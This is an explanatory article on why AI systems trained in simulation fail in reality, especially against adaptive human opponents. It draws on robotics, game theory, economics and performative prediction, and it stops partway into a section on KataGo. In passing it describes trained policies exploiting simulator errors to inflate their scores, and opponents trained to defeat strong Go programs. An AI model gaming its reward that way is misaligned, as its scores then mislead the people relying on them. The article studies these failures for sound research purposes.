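# Why AI trained in simulation can fail against human opponents

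## The gap between simulation and reality, with and without an opponent

Many AI systems do much of their training in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real setting. A robot takes its first steps on a simulated floor, and a customer-service agent handles its first complaints from simulated customers. These systems often perform worse in the real setting, and the difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Robotics researchers have worked on this gap for a long time and have good methods for shrinking it when it comes from errors in the simulated physics. But a person who wants the system to fail can watch how it behaves and then do whatever it handles worst, and an accurate simulation of floors, motors or software doesn't prevent that.

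### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score highest. The standard mathematical description of this process is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The transition rule T describes how the world works. The system also receives a numerical reward r. For a walking robot, the state includes the position and speed of every joint, the actions are motor commands, and the reward might be the distance covered since the last step, with a large deduction for a fall. The system seldom has access to the full state, so it works from an observation, such as a camera image.

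The rule by which the system picks its next action is its policy, π for short, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

which is the total reward over a whole attempt, averaged over many attempts because chance plays a part in each. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for a little less than early ones.

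A policy that starts from random motor commands falls many times before it learns to walk, and on a real robot each fall takes up time and may break a gearbox. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) says training stays mostly in simulators because real-world data is scarce and the consequences of bad actions can be unbearable. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) adds that simulated data is cheaper and faster to produce. The robotics company Figure used simulation to teach a robot to walk. According to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Figure collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", and the real robot then walked without any adjustment.

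### What the gap is and where it comes from

Da and colleagues define the gap for a policy as its score in the simulator minus its score in reality, on the same measure. With return as the measure,

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π).

If the score is the share of successful attempts, a robot that picks up 95 objects out of 100 in simulation and 70 out of 100 on a real table has a gap of 25 percentage points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute difference and separates this performance gap from the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a simulator can have many errors that don't affect the task, and a policy that tolerates the errors will still transfer. The sign of the difference is worth keeping when people are involved, since helpful people can make the real task easier than the simulated one.

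Errors in the simulated physics tend to make the gap positive, and bad luck is only part of the reason. Training favors any behavior that raises the simulated return, whether it is a real skill or exploits a simulator error. For example, if the simulated floor pushes back slightly too hard when a foot lands at an odd angle, training may eventually produce a gait that uses the extra force to bounce along. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can reach excellent simulated scores this way, and that transferring them to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

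Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by which part of the decision process differs. Observations differ when low sun shines into a real camera's lens but the simulated picture is clean. Actions differ when a real motor lags but the simulated one responds at once. Transitions differ when the same action in the same state leads to a different result. For example, a mug that stays put in a simulated gripper slides out of a real one because it is wet. Rewards differ when the simulator counts a result as a success that nobody would accept in practice. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

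The same four headings work for software agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurs when a user writes in Chinese but the program the agent calls expects English. The agent often understands the request and picks the right tool, but it fills in the tool's inputs in Chinese, so the call fails. In tests the paper cites, switching from English to Chinese instructions raised the error rate of GPT-5 from 13.5% to 28.5% and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. This is a gap in observations, because training had prepared the models mainly for English requests.

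### Remedies for errors in the physics

The most direct remedy, called system identification, is to measure the real system and correct the simulator. Engineers weigh the parts, time the delay between a command and the movement, record how the robot responds to a push, and set the simulator's numbers to match. But no choice of numbers will fit if the simulator's equations have the wrong form, for instance if they treat a soft object as rigid. In that case, engineers can train a second network on the differences between simulated and recorded movements and add its corrections to the simulator's output.

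Engineers who use domain randomisation take the opposite approach and assume that the simulator will be wrong. They vary its settings at random during training, so that the policy trains on heavy and light objects, slippery and rough surfaces, and bright and dim rooms. In symbols, training maximises the average of J_ξ(π) over settings ξ drawn from a distribution that the engineers choose. A policy that works across the whole range should also work in the real world, provided that real conditions lie inside that range. OpenAI trained a policy for a robotic hand this way, varying the size, mass and friction of the objects it handled, and the policy then worked on the physical hand.

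Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training, so some researchers start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves. Even then, tasks that need precise contact remain difficult. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy with domain randomisation to pick up objects, then raised the real table by 6 millimetres. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a gripper that had some give, the same policy, without retraining, lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

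The remaining standard remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing training on data from the real system. A few hundred real attempts would be far too few to teach a robot from scratch, but they may be enough to correct habits it learned in simulation. Some teams instead mix real and simulated data from the start. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend repeating a cycle of training in simulation, testing on the real system, and adjusting the simulator to match what happened. Methods like these have produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that race at champion level.

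### People who react

All of these remedies rely on the real setting staying much the same whatever the policy does. Engineers can measure the friction of a table top and use the measurement days later, and the robot's choice of grip does not alter it. A human opponent, however, may change their behaviour to make the robot fail.

To put this in symbols, let b be the other person's action and σ the rule by which that person chooses it. The next state now depends on both actions, and the transition rule that the system faces is

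T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

The simulator therefore has to model both T, the physics or software, and σ, the person's behavior, correctly. A drone simulator with flawless aerodynamics still misrepresents a race if the simulated rival brakes where a real one would not. If the person responds to the system's habits, σ depends on π, and the real return is J(π, σ(π)). Any change to the policy then also changes the environment it has to work in. Measurements from before the change are no longer enough to predict the result, which is why the remedies for physical error fail against an opponent who adapts.

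Robot simulators mostly leave this out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these simulators usually represent humans as simplified agents with preset movement patterns and a few basic reactions, and that a policy may come to depend on wrong assumptions about how people behave.

Whether the opponent is scripted or adaptive matters a good deal. A scripted opponent follows a rule that does not change in response to the system, so σ is fixed. Most scripted opponents are programs, such as a simulated fighter aircraft that chooses from the same few manoeuvres in every engagement. Even if the rule is elaborate, a system can learn its weaknesses with enough practice. An adaptive opponent observes the system and changes behaviour to exploit it. A burglar who learns when a night guard makes rounds is adaptive, and the guard's record against last year's burglars is poor evidence of how well the guard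 will do against this one.

Indifferent people have their own aims and don't care whether the system succeeds. A pedestrian who runs into the road to catch a bus is not trying to defeat a driverless car, nor is the customer who writes in Chinese trying to confuse the agent. Indifferent people can still cause large gaps between simulation and reality, because their behaviour is varied and simulators reproduce it badly. But they don't adapt their behaviour to the system's weaknesses, so ordinary data collection is useful. A company that records enough pedestrians will learn roughly what pedestrians do.

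Cooperative people also adjust their behaviour, but in the system's favour. They repeat themselves, guess what a clumsy question meant, and wait. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained language-model agents with simulated users, then had five doctoral students in computer science take the users' place in two guessing games. The agents tended to do better with the students than with the simulated users, so the gap, as defined above, was negative. The researchers attribute this to real users instinctively treating an agent as a collaborator. But five students whose job was to judge the agent's guesses fairly are a small and friendly sample, so it would be risky to extend the result to the general public.

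One person can switch between these roles. A customer may help a shop's agent find a missing order, notice that the agent gives a discount to anyone who complains, and start complaining.

### Lee's argument and a more hopeful view

Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has transformed some kinds of work and barely touched others. Lee starts with a remark by Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, that simulation works for walking because "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce the forces and friction between hand and handle, and a robot trained with slight errors in these can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Ropes and half-full wine glasses are harder still, and people are far more complex than any of these.

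Lee then applies the idea to work done on computers, and considers the gap very small in Go, programming and mathematics. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, and its skill carried over to games against humans. Programming languages have exact rules, so skills from a training environment transfer well to real programming. In mathematics, the language Lean lets a computer check proofs, so a laboratory can reward valid ones without asking a mathematician. Almost every white-collar profession, by contrast, involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which Lee considers "almost impossible to simulate". Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

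Even in robotics, progress may not be slow just because tasks are hard to simulate. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks at which the best system succeeds in at least 80% of attempts rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Large language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, which suggests that progress does not always require a faithful simulator of each task. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, so Lee's caution about general-purpose robots could still prove right.

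There is evidence for Lee's view about people in *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which tested one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, with different customers on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people as the customers, and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with leading language models playing the customers. Because only the customers changed, the gap of about 19 to 21 points comes entirely from the simulated people. The likely reason is that companies train these models to be helpful and explicit, and they stay that way when they play a customer, whereas real customers are vague, lose patience and change their minds.

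But the gap shrinks when researchers train models specifically to simulate customers. With such simulators from various teams, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with real people. Phan and colleagues trained one on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as shifting the goal a little at a time or refusing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with it scored an average of 29.5 when tested on nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. Because the test used only simulated users, it is still unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real customers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that only a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or beat a simpler method that trains on single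 replies in real conversations.

Joon Sung Park is more hopeful than Lee about where this can lead. Park became known at Stanford for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 AI characters, and now heads Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. Latent Space's podcast interview *Simulation* covers his work on "digital twins", models of about 1,000 real people. The twins reproduced people's attitudes and behaviour 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own responses. This comparison allows for people's inconsistency. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that is 85% as accurate matches that person's answers on 68% of questions.

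Park does not think today's general models are good enough. In another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he says that progress in simulating people has more or less levelled off with current methods. He attributes this to training on the web, which records what people say much better than what they do. He proposes training on purchases and on randomised experiments with real stakes, which show how behaviour changes when circumstances change. Park and Lee therefore roughly agree about current models but differ on whether the obstacle will last. Park has a company to promote, and the independent evidence is less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

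Park may be right, but people answering a survey gain nothing by proving the twin wrong. His method and the better simulated customers both aim to capture how people behave when they have no particular reason to defeat the model. Success would answer Lee's argument for much office work. Opponents are a separate problem, which can arise in both the easy and the hard subjects Lee describes. A computer can simulate the rules of Go perfectly, yet researchers have trained opponents that beat very strong Go programs, so Go only partly fits Lee's argument. Lee also counts cybersecurity among the fields where AI has advanced fastest, but a test that easily copies a network's software can't easily copy the people defending it.

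## Why an accurate simulator does not protect against an opponent who adapts

A simulated contest can be wrong about the physics or software, the opponent, or both. Some simple mathematics shows how much each kind of error can reduce the AI's performance, and why more accurate physics does not correct a wrong guess about the opponent.

### Physical error and opponent error

Game theorists call a Markov decision process with a second player a Markov game. The system in such a game never meets T and σ separately, only the combined transition rule T_σ, which averages T over the opponent's choices. With P as a shorter name for T_σ, and leaving out the states and actions,

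P = Σ_b σ T.

A simulator replaces T with T_sim and σ with σ_sim, and the system trains on the resulting P_sim. Total variation is a common measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If a simulated drone pilot brakes before a gate 80% of the time and the real pilot brakes 50% of the time, the distance between their braking probabilities is 0.3.

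The difference between the real and simulated rules splits into two sums:

P − P_sim = Σ_b σ (T − T_sim) + Σ_b (σ − σ_sim) T_sim.

The sum with T − T_sim depends on errors in the physics, and its total variation is at most ε_phys, the largest physical error for any action of the opponent. The sum with σ − σ_sim depends on errors about the opponent and contributes at most ε_opp, the distance between the real and simulated opponents. The total error ε therefore satisfies

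ε ≤ ε_phys + ε_opp.

The drone simulator can still be wrong by 0.3 even if its aerodynamics are flawless. The error may be smaller, because braking and not braking sometimes lead to the same position, but more work on the aerodynamics will not reduce it.

### What an error can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, converts ε into a limit on the gap between simulated and real scores. Take one policy, and let V_sim and V_real be its expected return from the same starting state in the simulator and in reality. Suppose that the engineers know the rewards, that these lie between 0 and R_max, and that ε is the largest error in P at any state and action. Then

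|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)².

(If a reward depends on the opponent's move, the next state can record the move, and the lemma still applies.)

At each step, an error of ε sends at most a share ε of the probability to the wrong next state. In the worst case, that probability moves from a state with the highest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ), to one worth nothing. The loss arrives one step later, so it is discounted by γ, and a single error loses at most γεR_max/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ), giving a total of at most γεR_max/(1 − γ)².

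With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, no policy can score more than 10, and the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90. An error of 0.001 therefore lowers the score by at most 0.09 points. A team that has measured its motors and floors carefully can accept that loss. An error of 0.5 gives a limit of 45 points, far above the maximum score, so under the lemma the policy may do as well in reality as in the simulator, or it may score zero.

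Part of that 45 comes from a loose proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual argument misplaces fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. They tracked the overlap between the two worlds instead. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the simulator and reality still agree on at least (1 − ε)^t of the probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the limit

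1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For an error of 0.001, the new limit is 0.089, almost the same as before. For an error of 0.5, it is about 8.2 out of 10. Lobel and Parr also built an example that reaches the limit exactly, so no proof can lower it without extra assumptions. The example can be read as a contest in which the simulated system collects a point at every step forever, while the real one runs a risk ε at each step of falling into a state where it earns no more points.

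The lemma compares how one fixed policy performs in two worlds, but engineers want to know about the policy that training selects. Lobel and Parr show that the policy with the best simulated score falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the lemma's limit, which is still under 0.2 points for an error of 0.001.

This mathematics still holds when the opponent adapts, but σ then depends on the policy, so nobody can measure ε before release. Even if a simulated opponent perfectly matches every recording of earlier contests, ε_opp for the new policy can be close to 1.

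### A game with perfect rules

Rock-paper-scissors has no physics for a simulator to get wrong. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the simulated opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Reinforcement learning will settle on paper because it is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against this opponent.

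A real opponent who notices that the system always plays paper will play scissors every time, and the system's average drops to −1. The physical error is zero, but the opponent error is 0.75 because scissors has gone from a quarter of the moves to all of them.

Choosing each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against anyone. Whether paper is the better choice depends on who turns up. If a share q of opponents play like the simulated one and the rest adapt, always playing paper averages

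0.25q − (1 − q) = 1.25q − 1,

which is above 0 only if q is more than 0.8. So the system needs over 80% of its real opponents to resemble the simulated one. The same arithmetic covers a single opponent who takes time to catch on. Over 100 rounds, paper comes out ahead on average only if the opponent needs more than 80 of them to notice, and a child would need far fewer. Half measures don't change the threshold either. A system that plays paper on half its turns and plays at random on the others halves both the gain and the loss.

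Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. Write J(π, σ) for the system's expected return when it plays π and the opponent plays σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is

v = max_π min_σ J(π, σ),

the best result the system can secure if the opponent always finds the best response. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that, in a finite game where players may randomise, v is also the lowest result to which the opponent can hold the system. The exploitability of a policy is the distance it can fall below that value:

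e(π) = v − min_σ J(π, σ).

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0. Random play has an exploitability of 0, the minimum, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Training that moves from random play to always playing paper gains 0.25 in the simulator, but the simulated score does not show the rise in exploitability.

A computer can work out the best response to a policy exactly in a small game, but in a large one, researchers freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) does this for policies trained with deep networks. The new opponent may miss the best attack, so a policy that passes may still have a weakness, and the method can underestimate exploitability but not overestimate it.

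### Training for the average and for the worst case

Engineers can try to solve the problem with domain randomisation, by varying the simulated opponent as they would vary friction. The objective is then

max_π E_{σ∼D} [J(π, σ)],

the average result over opponents drawn from some distribution D. This works well for people who differ from one another but don't react. Against people who do react it can fail completely, even with a wide range of opponents. Suppose that training uses three of them, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors, and picks one at random each round. Always playing paper averages 0 against this group. So does random play. Training has no reason to prefer either, although one has an exploitability of 1 and the other of 0. The simulated opponents between them use every move in the game, but none of them chooses a move in answer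 to what the system does.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with a worst case:

max_π min_{σ∈Σ} J(π, σ),

where Σ is a set of permitted opponents. They had robots in mind, not human rivals. Their idea was that an error in the physics acts like an unexpected force. A floor with more friction than the simulated one, for instance, resembles a hand dragging the foot backwards. So they trained a second network, the adversary, to apply forces at chosen points on a simulated robot and rewarded it whenever the robot did badly. On a one-legged hopping robot it pushed the foot, and on a pole balanced on a cart it pushed the middle of the pole.

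The robot's policy trains against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against the frozen policy, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues warn that if the adversary never changed, the policy could overfit to its particular pushes, which is the same failure as always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors. The more force the adversary is allowed, the more pessimistic the training is. With no force, it is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much, the robot can never succeed and learns nothing useful.

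They trained 50 policies for each task. Even with no adversary present at the test, their method gave a higher average reward than ordinary training on four of the five tasks and about the same on the fifth, an easy pole-balancing task. The policies also performed better under changes in mass and friction. All of these tests took place in simulation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the policy and create disturbances so aggressive that training becomes unstable. The paper's remedy is to score the policy on the ratio of its accumulated cost to the size of the disturbance.

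How well a strategy is protected against a human opponent depends on which opponents the designers include in Σ. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if the adversary can change at most a tenth of the simulated opponent's moves, the best worst-case strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. This strategy earns an average of at least 0.067 points a round against every opponent in Σ, but an opponent outside Σ can still take a third of a point a round from it by always playing scissors. Its exploitability is therefore one third, down from 1. If the adversary can change a sixth or more of the moves, Σ includes an opponent who plays at random, and the best worst-case strategy is also to play at random, which has an exploitability of 0.

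Designers can often justify a limit on Σ for errors in physics, because a floor will not suddenly push with extreme force. A limit is harder to justify when the opponent is a person looking for whatever the designers left out.

### What self-play guarantees

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does, and nobody has to specify in advance what opponents may do. In two-player zero-sum games this can lead to a strong guarantee, though the simplest version of self-play doesn't provide it.

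Suppose that each new copy learns the best response to the one before. The copies cycle endlessly from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. Every copy beats its predecessor, and every copy has an exploitability of 1. But together the copies play each move a third of the time, so a system that picks one of its saved copies at random each round can't be exploited. Gradual learning has the same problem. In Savcı's account, simple gradient-based self-play circles the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) without reaching it, while the average over time converges. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a proof by Bravo and Mertikopoulos that the average still converges when noise corrupts the scores the players see, provided that the equilibrium gives every move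 some probability.

The general result uses the idea of regret. A player's regret after N rounds is the number of points by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the player's actual total. A no-regret method is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. If both sides of a two-player zero-sum game learn by such a method, the exploitability of the system's average strategy after N rounds is at most

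(R₁ + R₂)/N,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two regrets. With enough rounds it becomes as small as anyone likes, without a single recording of a human player.

In such a game an accurate simulator is worth a great deal. Self-play tackles the opponent error and leaves the physical error, and the simulation lemma covers the physical error for every opponent at once. If a policy has exploitability e_sim in the simulated game, then its exploitability in the real one is at most

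e_sim + 2γε_phys R_max / (1 − γ)².

With a physical error of 0.001 and the numbers used earlier, the second term is 0.18 points out of 10. So accurate physics in the simulator does protect a system against people who adapt, as long as training has already made e_sim small.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the game. Random play in rock-paper-scissors averages 0 against the opponent who overuses rock, while always playing paper would average 0.25. If real opponents make predictable mistakes, a system that models those mistakes can do better than an equilibrium strategy, which is why planners of anti-poaching patrols have tried to model how poachers actually choose.

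### Where the guarantee lapses

With three players, the guarantee fails even if training is perfect. In one simple game, each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. If everyone chooses at random, everyone averages 0 and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and self-play may well find it. But if the trained system plays with two friends who have agreed to always match each other, it is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses an average of a point a round. If the friends vary their shared choice unpredictably, no strategy can do better. This equilibrium protects each player against one other player changing, but here two changed together.

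Training a system against copies of itself has a different weakness in games where the players' interests partly coincide, even with only two players. The copies could learn to drive on the left and never crash, which would be an equilibrium but would be useless in Paris, where people drive on the right. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that no-regret learning leads to Nash equilibria in zero-sum games, but only to weaker "coarse correlated" equilibria in general. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one fixed move while the others carried on as before. This does not guarantee that the system will do well with strangers who have other habits, and programs for the board game Diplomacy have played well among their own copies and badly among people.

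Imperfect training breaks the guarantee even in games that meet its conditions. The proofs apply to a strategy averaged over training, whereas developers of large systems normally keep only the last network. The proofs also assume that learning covers every position, but in a game as large as Go, a system that trains against copies of itself sees only the positions those copies tend to reach. An opponent who steers play elsewhere can reach positions the policy hasn't learned to handle, and researchers have beaten very strong Go programs with opponents trained for the purpose. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the underlying difficulty: with deep networks, the function that one player maximizes and the other minimizes is so irregular that finding the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard.

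Several methods can make the last network safer by pulling the policy towards a reference as it learns, which reduces the circling. The method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a snapshot of the policy that it replaces at intervals, while Savcı uses a running average. At commonly used settings, policies trained with the snapshot collapsed into an exploitable state in 10 of 40 runs and those trained with the running average in none, but across the full range of settings the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The running average also failed in some larger games when the pull was too strong. Learning levelled off with exploitability still around 0.1, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

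### When people respond to a model

Economists ran into the same problem half a century ago. They had fitted equations to past data on prices, wages and employment, and used them to simulate untried policies. In the standard model, next year's economy depends on this year's economy, policy and chance, through a rule that the economist estimates once and then treats as fixed. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this rule summarizes people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the rule. He concluded that such simulations could "provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

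His main example was inflation. Models fitted to past data implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. Thomas Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, made the point with American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards, and it usually kicks the ball away on the fourth if it is deep in its own half. Anyone who has watched a few games can predict the kick without understanding why teams do it. If the league allowed six attempts instead, the prediction would fail.

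Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. He thought this was partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors, and people usually change their habits slowly enough for this to work. But good forecasts under the old policy were no evidence that the models could predict behavior under a new one. Releasing a new AI system is like changing the policy, so a simulated opponent's match with earlier recordings is no evidence that it can predict how people will respond to the system.

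*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who try to get the result they want from a model that classifies them, whereas the people in Lucas's models are not trying to defeat the government. The paper begins with the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents would soon fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

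In the formal version, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on their features x. A second player, Contestant, can change x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so it changes x only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury scores when its decision is correct for the person's original features.

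Suppose each extra book costs 0.02 and the school wants families who already own more than 100. If it requires 100 books, any family with at least one book will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 200, only families who started with more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest, so the school gets the pupils it wanted. However, a family with 120 books then has to buy 80 more to qualify.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient and nearly optimal method for costs with this simple structure. For general costs, they proved that finding even a rough approximation to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless P = NP. They also tested the approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate and the spammers gamed the classifier only a little. This is encouraging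 for anyone training against people who adapt, because Jury needs only a reasonable estimate of people's costs, not a prediction of what they will do. However, an attacker may discover a way to make changes at a much lower cost, which would make that estimate wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, covered these cases in one framework. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model because people react to it. The obvious response is to retrain on the new data:

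θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(z; θ)],

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example z. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has caused returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once people had reacted to that other model. Neither property implies the other.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

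Lβ/α < 1.

Here L is the sensitivity of the data, or how far D(θ) moves per unit of change in the model. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes, and α is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large α means the loss has a well-defined lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most Lβ/α.

A traffic app illustrates the condition. Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when the app predicts none, and each minute of predicted delay diverts enough drivers to cut the real delay by half a minute. The app predicts 30 minutes, and the delay is 15. It retrains and predicts 15, and the delay is 22.5. The next delays are 18.75 and about 20.6, and the predictions converge on 20, which is correct once drivers have responded to it. With squared error as the loss, β and α are equal, so the condition is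 that L, here 0.5, is below 1. Now suppose each predicted minute cuts the delay by a minute and a half, so L is 1.5. A prediction of 30 removes the whole delay, so the app retrains and predicts 0, which brings back the 30-minute delay. The predictions alternate between 30 and 0 forever, although a prediction of 12 would have been correct.

An opponent who plays a best response can react more sharply than the drivers on this road. When a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with nearly equal probability, the slightest change in those probabilities can switch the opponent's best response from one move to another, so no finite L exists. Suppose a developer retrains the system every night on the opponent's latest moves, and the opponent studies each new version in the morning. The system plays paper and the opponent plays scissors, so the system learns to play rock. The opponent then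 plays paper, so the system learns to play scissors, and the opponent switches to rock. The system loses every day, even though each night's training data is perfectly accurate.

Finding a stable model is hard in general, even with methods other than retraining. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when Lβ/α is even slightly above 1, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method exists. This holds even if people respond in a simple, linear way.

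Farina and Perdomo avoided this problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. They proved that if a developer uses any no-regret method and then picks at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret, with no assumption about how people respond. In a zero-sum contest, a no-regret learner is also guaranteed that its average result won't stay below the value of the game, even against someone who studies every new version. But it learns from real losses, which may be acceptable for a spam filter that sees millions of messages but is much less acceptable for a fighter aircraft.

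### Learning the simulator as a game

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, apply game theory to the simulator itself. Developers often learn a simulator from data by minimising its average prediction error. A simulator can be right 99% of the time and wrong about one important transition, and a policy in training can learn to visit that transition again and again. They therefore propose choosing the simulator M_sim by

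min_{M_sim} max_π |V_π(M) − V_π(M_sim)|,

where M is the real environment and V_π is the expected return of policy π. One player looks for the policy whose simulated score is most misleading, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. Pinto and colleagues used an adversary to toughen the policy, while here the adversary is a policy and it toughens the simulator.

Searching over every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They run a policy in the real environment and reward it at each step by the size of the simulator's prediction error. The policy with the highest total reward is the one that accumulates the most error. They prove that this total, times a constant, is an upper limit on the gap for every policy, provided that similar states have similar values. (They call the result a duality, although the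 theorem gives only an upper limit.) In practice, they repeatedly search for such a policy, collect real data where the errors are large, and retrain the simulator on that data.

In five control tasks whose original data mostly avoided the difficult regions, the method cut the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. The average error didn't always improve. On the pendulum task it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This trade-off is intended, because a policy is more likely to fail there.

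New policies trained entirely inside the learned simulators came close to the best possible score in the "real" environment on all four tasks in this test, while policies from a conventionally learned simulator failed on three. The "real" environment was itself a standard physics simulator, so the result concerns transfer from one simulator to another.

The tasks, such as swinging up a pole and reaching for a target, did not involve a human opponent. The theory also assumes a fixed M, and a person who reacts to the policy would change M. One could extend the method to contests by letting the search choose the opponent's actions as well as the system's. That should make T_sim more accurate in situations an opponent might steer the game into, but the engineers would still have to decide how σ_sim should play there.

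## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A computer can simulate the rules perfectly, so the physical error ε_phys is zero. If a program trained by self-play does badly against somebody, the cause therefore has to be the opponent.

Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. David Wu created it, and volunteers contribute computing time to train it.

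### How KataGo learns, and what a visit is

KataGo is built around a neural network that takes a board position, suggests likely next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network can play on its own, but KataGo plays much better when it also looks ahead.

The looking ahead is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the search follows one line of play, choosing a move for each side in turn. In AlphaZero, the program whose method KataGo extends, it chooses the move a with the highest value of

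Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

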